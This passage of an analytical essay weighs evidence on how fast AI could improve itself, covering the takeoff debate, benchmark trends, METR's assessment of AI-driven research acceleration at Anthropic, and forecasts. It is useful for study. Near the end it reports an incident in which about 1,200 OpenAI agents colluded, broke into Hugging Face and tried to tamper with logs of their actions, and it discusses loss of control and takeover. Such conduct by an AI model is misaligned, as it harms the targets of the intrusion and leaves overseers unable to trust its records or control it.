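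Yudkowsky agreed that forerunners would exist but doubted that they would have smaller versions of the same effects. Fermi's reactor could almost sustain a reaction an hour before it succeeded, but that had no practical importance. A year before Bitcoin, nobody had launched a currency with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. AlphaGo added only a little to existing technology but broke the trend in Go. A small change in design can produce a large change in ability, and a small change in ability can have a large effect on the world if it removes the last obstacle to doing something.

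In the live discussion, Christiano asked when AI would overtake people at improving AI. Suppose human researchers contribute one unit of progress a year, while AI contributes a quarter of a unit at first and doubles its contribution every year.

| Year | People | AI | Total | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 | – |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 20% |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 33% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 50% |
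| 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 67% |

AI's contribution overtakes people's in the fourth year, and total progress speeds up without jumping. Christiano expected AI's usefulness to be doubling about once a year when it matched human output, with later doublings perhaps taking less time. Progress could jump within weeks only if AI's contribution jumped around the time it overtook people's. He allowed for one exception, in which people refused for unrelated reasons to use AI in research and then suddenly changed their minds.

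Yudkowsky questioned whether anyone could measure this contribution. He expected the important systems to be unusual prototypes, and he thought regulation and slow adoption would keep weaker AI from adding much to economic output. So a company might go from an interesting prototype to a dangerous one without the years of rapid economic growth that Christiano expected.

Coding assistants offer a partial test. In 2021, Yudkowsky said OpenAI's Codex had suddenly appeared at a surprisingly high level. Christiano thought it was still nearly useless and predicted a series of slightly better assistants that would eventually speed up programming a great deal. That is roughly what happened over the next five years, and companies invested on the enormous scale he expected. This favours Christiano's account of the approach to human-level AI. It is weaker evidence about what happens after that point,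 because Yudkowsky's argument allows for useful systems before a jump.

### How often technologies jump

In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), AI Impacts reviewed the usual arguments for a jump, including those from human evolution and AlphaZero. It found none convincing enough to raise the odds of a jump above those for technologies in general, which it considered very low.

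Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts also searched the history of technology for jumps. They found ten that clearly amounted to more than a century of progress, and 53 that were smaller or less certain. The ten included the first nuclear weapons, the steamship *Great Eastern* and the George Washington Bridge. The ship and the bridge resulted largely from decisions to build something much bigger, so they resemble a jump in spending more than a discovery. Nuclear weapons are the better precedent for Byrnes's argument, because they depended on a newly discovered physical process.

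A fast takeoff requires a jump much smaller than a century of progress, so it may be more likely in any given decade than the ten large jumps in recorded history suggest. Three years of progress in one year is only two years ahead of schedule, and AI Impacts found many more small jumps than large ones. The counts also don't give a rate of jumps, because Grace and colleagues looked especially at cases people had suggested as likely jumps.

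### An acceleration that people caused

The trend in AI capabilities did change in 2024. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index had grown about 90% faster since April of that year than before, using data up to December 2025. The new rate was about 15 points a year, so the old one must have been about

15 / 1.9 ≈ 8 points a year

The change came around the time developers began training reasoning models with large amounts of reinforcement learning. OpenAI released the first of these, o1, a few months after Epoch's breakpoint, but a date estimated from scattered scores could easily be wrong by that much. Self-improvement is a poor explanation for the change, because even in early 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive.

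This is the best recent evidence that new methods can speed up AI without the software loop, but the effect was limited. Each year after the change produced about 1.9 years of progress at the old rate, short of three years in one, and the index then rose at a steady rate instead of continuing to accelerate. Reinforcement learning was an old technique, and developers increased the compute they used for it over several generations of models. The change therefore looks more like the gradual spread of a good method than the sudden arrival Byrnes has in mind.

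A hidden threshold should also have had many chances to appear as training compute grew 10,000-fold since 2020. If modest increases in scale often caused jumps like the one from chimpanzees to humans, the index should have shown one by now. A threshold could still lie beyond the range developers have tried, or depend on a design they haven't used.

### From 0.5% to 62.7% in six months

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 seem at first to show such a jump. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar interactive games without instructions, so a player must explore each one to find its goal. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

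The foundation produced these scores using the same supporting software for every model. When it tested Astra on the same day with software that included OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's memory of the game, Astra scored 99.9%. Changing only the software around the model thus raised the score by 37 points.

A large rise can also come from a steady improvement in reliability. Suppose a task requires 50 correct steps in a row. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time completes it with probability

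0.90⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%

while a system that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds with probability

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61%

The error rate per step has fallen tenfold, which might take several ordinary improvements, but the score has gone from almost nothing to well over half. ARC-AGI-3 uses a different scoring rule, so this only illustrates how a threshold in one task can appear without a jump in the underlying ability. The threshold still matters to anyone who needs that task done. But other tasks need five steps or 5,000, so their thresholds come at different times and usefulness across the economy rises more smoothly.

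The choice of benchmark exaggerates the effect. Designers of a new test look for problems that people find easy and current models almost always fail, so scores start low. Developers then work on the weakness the test exposes. Among dozens of benchmarks, a few will always be at the stage where scores rise fastest.

Epoch's broader index rose only about seven points in those six months, its usual pace of 14 points a year. If general ability had jumped as far as the ARC-AGI-3 scores suggest, scores on many unrelated tests should have risen above their trends at the same time. Three years of progress in one year would add about 42 points to the index.

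The case is still relevant to Byrnes's argument, because working out an unfamiliar game resembles the ability he says language models lack. Their rapid gains make it harder to argue that they can't learn this at all. The gains don't show whether they can keep it up for months in a business or scientific project, where the goals are less clear and mistakes may go unnoticed for a long time. Nor do they show that people alone caused the improvement, since by 2026 AI was writing much of the code at leading companies. The acceleration of 2024 is much clearer evidence on that point.

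## What is driving the acceleration measured in 2026?

To separate AI's contribution to progress from people's, researchers need records that AI companies usually keep secret. METR's staff got access to many such records while working inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks AI was probably responsible for most of the speedup.

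### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

About two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal benchmark scores, measures of algorithmic efficiency, training compute, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. Anthropic did not pay METR but let it use Anthropic's models for free, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). One member of the METR team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

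The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall uncertainty is wider than that interval, and it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. It applies the estimate only to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can check.

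METR's estimate relies partly on models that nobody outside Anthropic has used. Three of them finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic had already reported a 1.7-fold acceleration in the system card it published with Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains.

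Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR's two possible explanations are that the figures for Anthropic's earlier progress are too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

An error in the earlier figures could easily change the measured acceleration substantially. If Anthropic's scores now rise by 26 points a year, that is 1.9 times an earlier pace of 13.7 points, but only 1.4 times an earlier pace of 18.6. METR also lists reasons to think Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. If it was, part of the acceleration is a return to a more normal pace, which AI need not have caused.

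The comparison period began around the time of the 2024 acceleration that Epoch AI found, so the old pace was not slow by the industry's historical standards. An AI-driven doubling on top of that would be remarkable. METR had considered a large acceleration unlikely because improvements get harder to find and progress depends heavily on growing compute. The acceleration also surprised Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

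### Why the public trend looks straight

Epoch AI's public index shows no such change and was still rising at about 14 points a year in November. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* concedes that the results from Anthropic's public models alone could also be explained by a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace. Anthropic's earlier analysis fits that explanation fairly well. In it, the trend through Anthropic's models up to Claude Opus 4.6 rose by about 13.6 points a year, and Opus 4.7 was only about one point above that trend.

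This is the best public evidence against an acceleration, and METR answers it with scores from the unreleased models. The answer is plausible because outsiders see progress only after a delay, but they have to trust scores they can't reproduce.

A second possible reason for the difference is that Epoch's trend follows the best model from any company. If Anthropic began the period behind its rivals, it could have improved much faster than before without moving the public trend, because its first gains would only have closed the gap. In that case, Anthropic's faster pace would not yet mean that AI as a whole was advancing faster.

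Individual scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, which is about seven points wide. A company improving by 26 points a year instead of 14 would need about seven months to get that far ahead of the old trend. If Anthropic keeps up the faster pace and releases the resulting models, the difference should become clear during 2027, unless the tests have become too easy to measure it. METR notes that many of Anthropic's benchmarks are already close to being too easy.

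Sales have accelerated more visibly, but they are weak evidence about technical progress. Todd finds in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing about three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. Their combined revenue can therefore accelerate even if each company grows at a constant rate.

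Suppose one company starts with revenue of 90 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with 10 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, because the faster company makes up more of the total each year. METR's measurement avoids this problem by following one company.

### How much of the speedup METR credits to AI

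METR is confident that faster growth in Anthropic's training compute, the simplest alternative explanation, did not cause the acceleration.

METR's guess is that about 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI. To see what this means, set Anthropic's old pace at 1 and its present pace at 2. AI then accounts for 0.8 of the extra 1, so without AI the pace would be 1.2:

2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7

On this reading, AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. That is less than the doubling in the headline, because other causes also raised the pace.

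The 80% figure applies only to October 2026. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part when progress first sped up in late 2025, and that AI's contribution grew later. If AI's share of the acceleration had risen evenly from 10% to 80% over the year, its average share would have been 45%. AI could therefore account for most of the acceleration in October but less than half of it over the whole year.

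Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people. They said it could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers described "signs of life" in that direction. The loop METR studied therefore still includes people.

Outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80%. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says the redactions removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of forecasts and bottlenecks. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion.

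METR could still state its main conclusions freely and disclose which of them relied on redacted evidence. Its researchers disagreed about how to interpret what they saw, though most of the project's staff estimated a doubling. Readers can compare the published AECI results with public scores, but they have to rely almost entirely on METR's judgement about what caused the acceleration.

### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

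Ajeya Cotra argues in three steps, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), that the assessment's finding implies a much larger effect on researchers. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

The first step concerns software. Training compute kept growing at its usual rate, so better algorithms had to supply all the extra progress. Suppose they normally supply half of progress, or 0.5 out of a total of 1. To raise the total to 2 while compute still supplies 0.5, they have to supply 1.5, which is three times as much as before. More generally, if software's usual share is s, software progress has to become this many times faster:

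(1 + s) / s

This gives a software speedup of 2.5 times if software normally supplies two-thirds of progress, and 3 times if it supplies half. If it supplies 41%, software progress would have to become 3.4 times faster. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

The second step goes from software progress to research labour. Cotra assumes the Cobb–Douglas formula with equal weights for labour and experiment compute. If experiment compute stays on its old path, labour has to rise by the square of the speedup:

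2² = 4 and 3² = 9

So AI would have had to make researchers 4 to 9 times as productive. If labour had a weight of only one-third, as OpenAI's spending suggests, the same speedups would require making them 8 to 27 times as productive.

The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find, which happens sooner when progress is faster. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and chips was enough to keep progress steady. If staff numbers keep growing at the old rate, AI has to help more and more just to maintain the faster pace. Cotra guesses that after several months at that pace, the uplift needed from AI may be about tenfold, though she says it could be substantially more or less.

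The simple growth model from earlier gives an idea of how uncertain this last step is. Suppose algorithmic efficiency normally triples every year and has been improving 2.5 times as fast for four months. It is now 3^(1.5/3), or about 1.7, times further ahead than it would have been. The initial labour uplift was 2.5² = 6.25. If the returns to software research, r, are 1, research effort has to be 1.7 times higher to keep up the pace, which means that labour has to be three times higher:

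6.25 × 3 ≈ 19

If r is 2, the same calculation gives about 11, close to Cotra's figure. If experiment compute has followed its earlier trend, a tenfold uplift and a much higher one are both reasonable readings of the evidence.

If AI labour alone caused the 2.5-fold speedup, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute must be higher than 0.5, because at 0.5 compute bottlenecks would cap the speedup at twofold. The cap could still be sixfold or thirtyfold, or there could be no cap.

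### Do Anthropic's researchers work ten times faster?

Cotra notes that her figure is surprisingly close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, staff using its most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express.

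Infobae reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence. People gave them quickly, with little thought, and individual gains don't translate directly into gains for the whole company. Twelve is close to Cotra's central guess, but her range is so wide that five or twenty would have fit almost as well.

The staff may also have been answering a different question. Cotra's tenfold uplift means that researchers would do everything ten times as fast. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, calls this kind of gain serial labour acceleration. Under the test in its post *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, AI gives a fourfold gain if Anthropic would be equally happy to give it up and have its technical staff work four hours for every hour that passed. They could use the extra time for meetings, thinking and writing as well as programming. The post judged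 it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was giving it a fourfold gain in this sense. An employee answering a quick poll might instead think only of tasks that went well with AI.

In a more careful survey by METR (2026), technical workers estimated that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, but that it made them three times as fast at the median. They estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 by March 2027. Anthropic's staff have better models and more experience with them, so their gains could be larger. But a jump to 12 by October 2026 would be far above what these workers expected.

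The amount of code merged is a less subjective measure. Anthropic reported that each contributor merged eight times as much code a day into its shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, applied several standard economic models to this figure. If each line of code is as good and as concise as before, all the models imply that coding agents more than double a researcher's total output. Kwa presented this as a personal opinion that others at METR disagree with, and only an AI model had checked the mathematics.

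As a rough illustration, suppose coding has a weight of one-half in research and everything else stays the same. Eight times as much code then multiplies research output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. With a weight of one-third, output doubles. But if AI writes twice as many lines to do the same job, the amount of useful code rises only fourfold, and the multipliers fall to 2 and about 1.6.

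The condition about quality probably fails to some extent. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because it measures the quantity of code. The code count makes a considerable uplift by mid-2026 plausible, but it doesn't show whether researchers were twice or six times as productive, and it doesn't cover the internal models that arrived after June.

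Anthropic has also started to measure the share of its research that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. That share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* reports that Claude did at least large chunks of the work on more than 90% of the research, including the part it led. Claude did not work fully autonomously on any of the kinds of research that Anthropic measured.

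These shares can't be turned directly into a speedup, but they give some idea of where one would have to come from. Suppose the 26% that Claude leads once took 26% of researchers' time and now takes none. The rest of the work would still take 74% of the old time, so researchers would be only 1.35 times as fast. To become ten times as fast, they would also have to do the remaining work about 7.4 times as fast:

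0.74 / 0.1 = 7.4

A tenfold uplift in August would therefore have had to come mostly from work that people still led. This fits what Anthropic's staff told METR about AI assistance, but an uplift that large would be hard to reach this way, because research managers still have to choose projects and understand results, and an assistant doesn't shorten the wait for a training run.

### A smaller role for AI that fits the same scores

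Cotra's calculation assumes that experiment compute and human staff grew no faster than before, but METR's published conclusion rules out faster growth only in training compute. A company can keep growing its training runs at the old rate while giving its researchers many more chips for experiments. Anthropic's revenue rose about fivefold in the first five months of 2026, so it had more money for both chips and staff.

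If software progress became 2.5 times as fast, the Cobb–Douglas formula with equal weights requires labour times experiment compute to be 2.5² = 6.25 times what the old trend would have given. Many combinations of labour and compute give that product. The ones below are illustrations, not estimates of what Anthropic had.

| Case | Experiment compute against old trend | Human staff against old trend | AI's uplift to labour | AI's share of the software speedup |
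|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 1× | 1× | 6.3× | 100% |
| More chips | 2× | 1× | 3.1× | 62% |
| More chips and more staff | 2× | 1.5× | 2.1× | 40% |

The shares divide the speedup by logarithms, as before. Benchmark scores would be the same in every row because they measure only how good the models became. AI could therefore account for nearly all of the acceleration or less than half of it, depending on how many chips the researchers had and how many people Anthropic hired.

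METR saw staff numbers and several kinds of compute data, so its guess of 80% is better informed than any calculation from public figures. If METR fully accounted for experiment compute, the scenario in the last row is unlikely, but the published version doesn't give enough detail to tell whether it did.

A speedup that comes entirely from AI labour may still not be purely a software gain, because Anthropic may have run its agents on more chips. Suppose the uplift is sixfold but would have been only threefold with last year's number of chips for running agents. Better models would then explain a threefold gain and the extra chips a further doubling, but both would count as "due to AI".

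Compute for experiments might also become a constraint later. METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, and concluded that there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration. But its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and it isn't confident in this conclusion. Since Anthropic redacted the details, outsiders can't tell whether chips for experiments are plentiful or whether their number has been growing quickly enough so far. Only a plentiful supply would suggest that AI could keep improving itself through software without more hardware.

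### Twice the old pace, or twice the pace without AI?

In August, before METR finished its assessment, Anthropic gave a more cautious account in its Risk Report, saying that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reports that the company had become less confident in this judgement because its most concrete tests had started to saturate and no longer showed improvement.

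METR read a private version of the same report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that version gave a central estimate just below two and considered it more likely to be too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

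METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. In May, METR (2026) criticised the staff survey behind Anthropic's previous report as too small and loosely worded to provide much evidence. METR also objected that the report's argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it. The November assessment found what looks like this kind of acceleration.

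Some of the disagreement comes from using different baselines. METR's estimate of a doubling is relative to Anthropic's pace before October 2025, while the August statement, as Benzinga describes it, is relative to how fast the work would go without AI. If the pace has doubled and AI explains 80% of the increase, progress is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, so both METR's estimate and "not yet by a factor of 2" are correct.

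Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing the risks of its models, uses another comparison. As Cotra explains, the July version sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" with two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate it had sustained before AI contributed much to research, and the speedup must plausibly come from AI automating research, not from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

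Cotra thinks the company has already crossed this threshold. Anthropic said in the prospectus for its planned stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" it. METR's 1.9 is close enough to two that the choice of baseline could determine whether the threshold has been crossed. The policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, so if Anthropic progressed unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025, the right comparison would be a faster earlier period, which would lower the ratio. The policy requires only that AI is a plausible cause, which is easier to establish than METR's 80%.

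Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to state exactly how much. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement.

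McCandlish promised a report within weeks on the speed of progress at Anthropic and on where the company stands against its own policy. Without describing any training methods, the report could give the growth rates of experiment compute, research staff and chips used for running agents, before and after October 2025. Outsiders could then answer the main question about causes by working out how much of the speedup is not due to growth in those inputs and so may be due to better AI.

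## What odds do forecasters give the routes, and what depends on them?

METR's assessment describes how fast one company was improving its models in October 2026. To judge whether a fast takeoff could follow, we need forecasts, which give probabilities from 8% to 75%. Much of that range comes from forecasters answering different questions.

### Will the software loop accelerate by itself?

In the discussion under a post by Greenblatt and Mallen, Ryan Greenblatt put the chance that a "software-only singularity" (another name for a software intelligence explosion) is feasible at roughly 50%. He set a high bar for it, requiring effective compute to rise more than 500-fold above its existing trend. That rise equals about five years of algorithmic progress at 3.5-fold a year.

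A commenter asked why software should advance faster than everything else. AI has progressed through combined growth in chips, spending and algorithmic efficiency. Chip production has always been slower to scale up than algorithms, so past trends already reflect that difference.

Greenblatt replied with an estimate of what extra research labour achieves. He assumed that labour had grown 1.6-fold a year and compute fourfold, and that researchers with a tenth of their compute would work about 2.5 times more slowly. This last guess gives compute a weight of 0.4 in research and labour a weight of 0.6. Another reader found a mistake in the calculation, and Greenblatt accepted the correction. The corrected version gives effective returns of

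0.6 × ln 3.5 / (0.4 × ln 4 + 0.6 × ln 1.6) ≈ 0.9

which is just below the threshold of 1. But Greenblatt had also come to think that doubling algorithmic efficiency roughly quadruples the research labour AI can supply, because better algorithms make AI researchers abler as well as cheaper. That would double the result to 1.8. Since one uncertain conversion decides which side of the threshold the answer falls on, the 50% is mostly a judgement.

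In their paper for Forethought, Davidson and Houlden give odds of about 60% to a less demanding event, in which progress accelerates after AI fully automates research but could stop accelerating long before a 500-fold gain.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives lower odds. The group, which also wrote *AI 2027*, focuses on "research taste", or skill at choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. It expects experiment compute to become the main constraint once AI does all the coding, so further progress will depend on getting more out of each experiment. The group based its estimate of how fast AI's research taste would improve on how quickly AI had moved through the range of human ability on other measures.

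In the model's median case, improvements in taste alone are not enough to make successive doublings of AI's research speedup shorter, and each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before. The doublings get shorter in 38% of simulations. In *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 30% less time than the last, and the doublings shorten at least that quickly in only 17% of the new simulations.

GovAI's September 2026 paper on intelligence explosions gives no probability. Its 22 authors include the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They conclude that preliminary evidence suggests a software-driven explosion is possible. They think the productivity gains from automating AI research have not been large enough to set one off, but that gains from newer systems are "likely approaching that threshold".

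The 22-author paper uses estimates of r from three areas of AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed at the average of these estimates and nothing else held research back, progress would become ten times faster in about 17 months. But two of the three 90% ranges extend below 1, and the widest runs from 0.38 to 2.7. The paper calls the evidence on compute shortages mixed and says there is no direct evidence on how much slow steps such as training runs would matter.

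The list of authors shows that the idea has support well beyond the companies and forecasting groups that promoted it. But the list adds little to the evidence, because the claim about approaching the threshold relies on the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues that METR called "very loose".

### Forecasts that let hardware grow

In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a 30% chance that AI would get from fully automated coding to superintelligence in less than a year, and a 60% chance that it would do so in less than three. His forecast covers any combination of routes. He defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds the best people by twice as much as the best people exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

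With Lifland's settings, the model gave a 26% chance of a takeoff within a year and a 43% chance of one within three. It includes growth in the developer's computing power but not AI that designs chips, runs factories or automates the wider economy. Lifland raised the one-year figure by 4 percentage points and the three-year figure by 17, mainly to allow for these omissions and for laboratories switching to research that needs less compute. In his view, then, hardware matters mostly by speeding up takeoffs that would otherwise be slow.

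In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added a step to the forecasting model for the training run needed to turn better methods into a better AI. This made very fast takeoffs less likely. Lifland's colleague Brendan Halstead made two adjustments to the simulated time from automated coding to AI that matches top experts at nearly everything. To allow for automated chipmaking, he capped that time at two, five or ten years, or left it uncapped, with equal probability. To allow for unknown delays, he added a 25% chance of a six-month minimum. Both adjustments are guesses, but the first, like Lifland's, treats hardware as a limit on how slow a takeoff can be.

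METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a small pilot study of 8 people with experience forecasting AI and 10 "superforecasters", who have strong records on many kinds of questions. Participants estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would be at least three times as fast. The median estimate was 20% among the AI forecasters and 8% among the superforecasters.

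Both groups thought a large acceleration in physical computing power was unlikely and that post-training methods were the most likely to speed up. Of these forecasts, this comes closest to directly comparing hardware and software. When METR asked them to suppose that AI did better than people on month-long research projects, the medians moved to 20.5% and 18%, so much of the original disagreement seems to have been about how soon AI could do such work. But the groups were very small, and individual answers to several questions differed by several orders of magnitude.

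Greenblatt and Mallen instead ask whether AI could become powerful enough to take over before it has raised chip production to more than ten times what existing trends would give. If AI surpasses top human experts before 2040, Greenblatt thinks there is a 75% chance that developers could reach takeover-capable AI without such an expansion, and about a 60% chance that they actually would.

### Why the odds can't rank the routes

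| Forecast | Date | Event | Chance | Fixed hardware? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | about 2025 | Software explosion of more than 500-fold above trend is feasible | about 50% | Yes |
| Greenblatt and Mallen | about 2025 | Takeover-capable AI is feasible before AI expands chip production more than tenfold | 75% | No |
| Forethought | 2025 | Software progress accelerates after full automation | about 60% | Yes |
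| METR | August 2025 | Six years' growth in effective compute within two years, before 2029 | 20% and 8% | No |
| AI Futures Project, simulations | December 2025 | Better research taste alone makes doublings shorter | 38% | Yes |
| AI Futures Project, Lifland | December 2025 | Superintelligence within one year of automated coding | 30% | No |
| AI Futures Project, Lifland | December 2025 | Superintelligence within three years of automated coding | 60% | No |

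Someone could consistently believe both the highest and the lowest of these figures. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will automate research early enough to affect progress before 2029, and a 60% chance that a threefold acceleration would follow. The chance of both is

0.3 × 0.6 = 18%

which is close to the 20% in the pilot study. The forecaster would look like an optimist about the software loop on one question and a sceptic on the other.

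The wording of a question can also change forecasts a great deal. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date was 2047 for AI outperforming people at every task and 2116 for AI being able to do every occupation, although the two events sound nearly the same.

The odds for different routes don't have to add up to 100%, because several routes could work. The chip loops have higher published odds of accelerating by themselves than the software loop, but they would take much longer to start.

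None of the forecasters in the table gives separate odds for a discovery by people or for a threshold that ordinary progress could cross. Greenblatt and Mallen include both in their 75%. If we accept that figure and the 50% for a software explosion, paths without an explosion must account for at least 25 percentage points. But AI would also cause one of those paths, a single large speedup from automated research that doesn't keep accelerating. Others are a surge in chip purchases and a slow advance by a developer with no serious competitors. We can't tell how the 25 points are divided among them.

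The forecasts are also not fully independent. Tom Davidson contributed to both the Forethought estimate and the 22-author paper. Greenblatt has written with the AI Futures Project, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads many of its forecasts, relies partly on Greenblatt's and Lifland's opinions to estimate how fast AI's help with coding is growing. The superforecasters are the most independent group and gave the lowest figure, though they also knew less about AI research. Agreement among the rest is weaker evidence than if they had reached their views separately.

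### What METR's November assessment would change

On 16 August 2026, the AI Futures Project published its last forecast before the assessment, and it had not revised that forecast by 24 November. Earlier that year, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The August forecast contains a simple formula that shows how the new evidence could bring this date forward. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made software engineers twice as fast, that the gain above 1 doubled every five months, and that automated coding would arrive when engineers were 20 times as fast. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

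5 × log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 21 months

from August 2026, or until about May 2028. If engineers had already been ten times as fast in October, the same formula would give

5 × log₂(19 / 9) ≈ 5 months

and automated coding would arrive around March 2027. Ajeya Cotra's tenfold estimate covers all research labour at one company and is very uncertain, so this is only an illustration. It also changes when a takeoff might begin, without showing how fast it would go. In December 2025, Kokotajlo had expected little evidence about takeoff speed during the following year, and thought that disagreements about how to model it mattered more than the exact inputs.

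The assessment has a more surprising implication for the pilot study. METR's baseline already included the roughly 1.9-fold acceleration of 2024. If Anthropic then sped up another 1.9-fold, its pace would be

1.9 × 1.9 ≈ 3.6

times the older one, which is above the study's threefold threshold. This assumes that Anthropic's earlier progress matched the industry's and that a point on the index always represents the same growth in effective compute. The pace would also have to last for two years. The public index is still well short of threefold.

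People seem to have caused the first speedup and AI most of the second, but the forecast question counts growth in effective compute from any source, so the event would not show which route had caused it if it happened.

### Who would notice, and who would have a say

The software loop could run inside one company, using chips it already has. GovAI estimates that OpenAI could run AI researchers equivalent to between 2 million and 200 million people, if expert-level AI costs about as much to run as today's models. A company could greatly expand its research without hiring anyone or ordering machines, so the usual signs of industrial growth would not appear.

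AI companies use their newest systems internally before releasing them. According to GovAI, existing reporting laws either don't properly cover this use or don't specify which measurements a company must report. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that outsiders depend on incomplete information that companies choose to release. METR's redacted assessment shows that an acceleration is hard to judge from outside even when the company cooperates.

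Secrecy would also affect who holds power. GovAI warns that a state might turn a modest lead in military technology into a decisive one, and that rivals who feared this might attack first. Officials or executives with private access to the best systems could use those systems against the institutions meant to restrain them. People inside the company might also lose control, because they would take part in less of the research and have fewer chances to notice mistakes. GovAI's example is the July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents, each meant to work alone on a security test, coordinated through a makeshift message board and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The agents also tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

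The chip route would involve many more firms and governments. Greenblatt and Mallen imagine OpenAI selling AI labour to ASML to speed up chip production before anyone has AI that could take over. The world could then see that AI was transforming industry, and the time needed to build factories would slow the next advance. ASML and the Dutch government could also demand a say in how OpenAI used its AI, because OpenAI would depend on them.

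This protection has a gap. When Greenblatt and Mallen wrote, AI accounted for only about 15% of the most advanced chips that TSMC made. If TSMC had moved all of that production to AI, output would have risen by a factor of

1 / 0.15 ≈ 6.7

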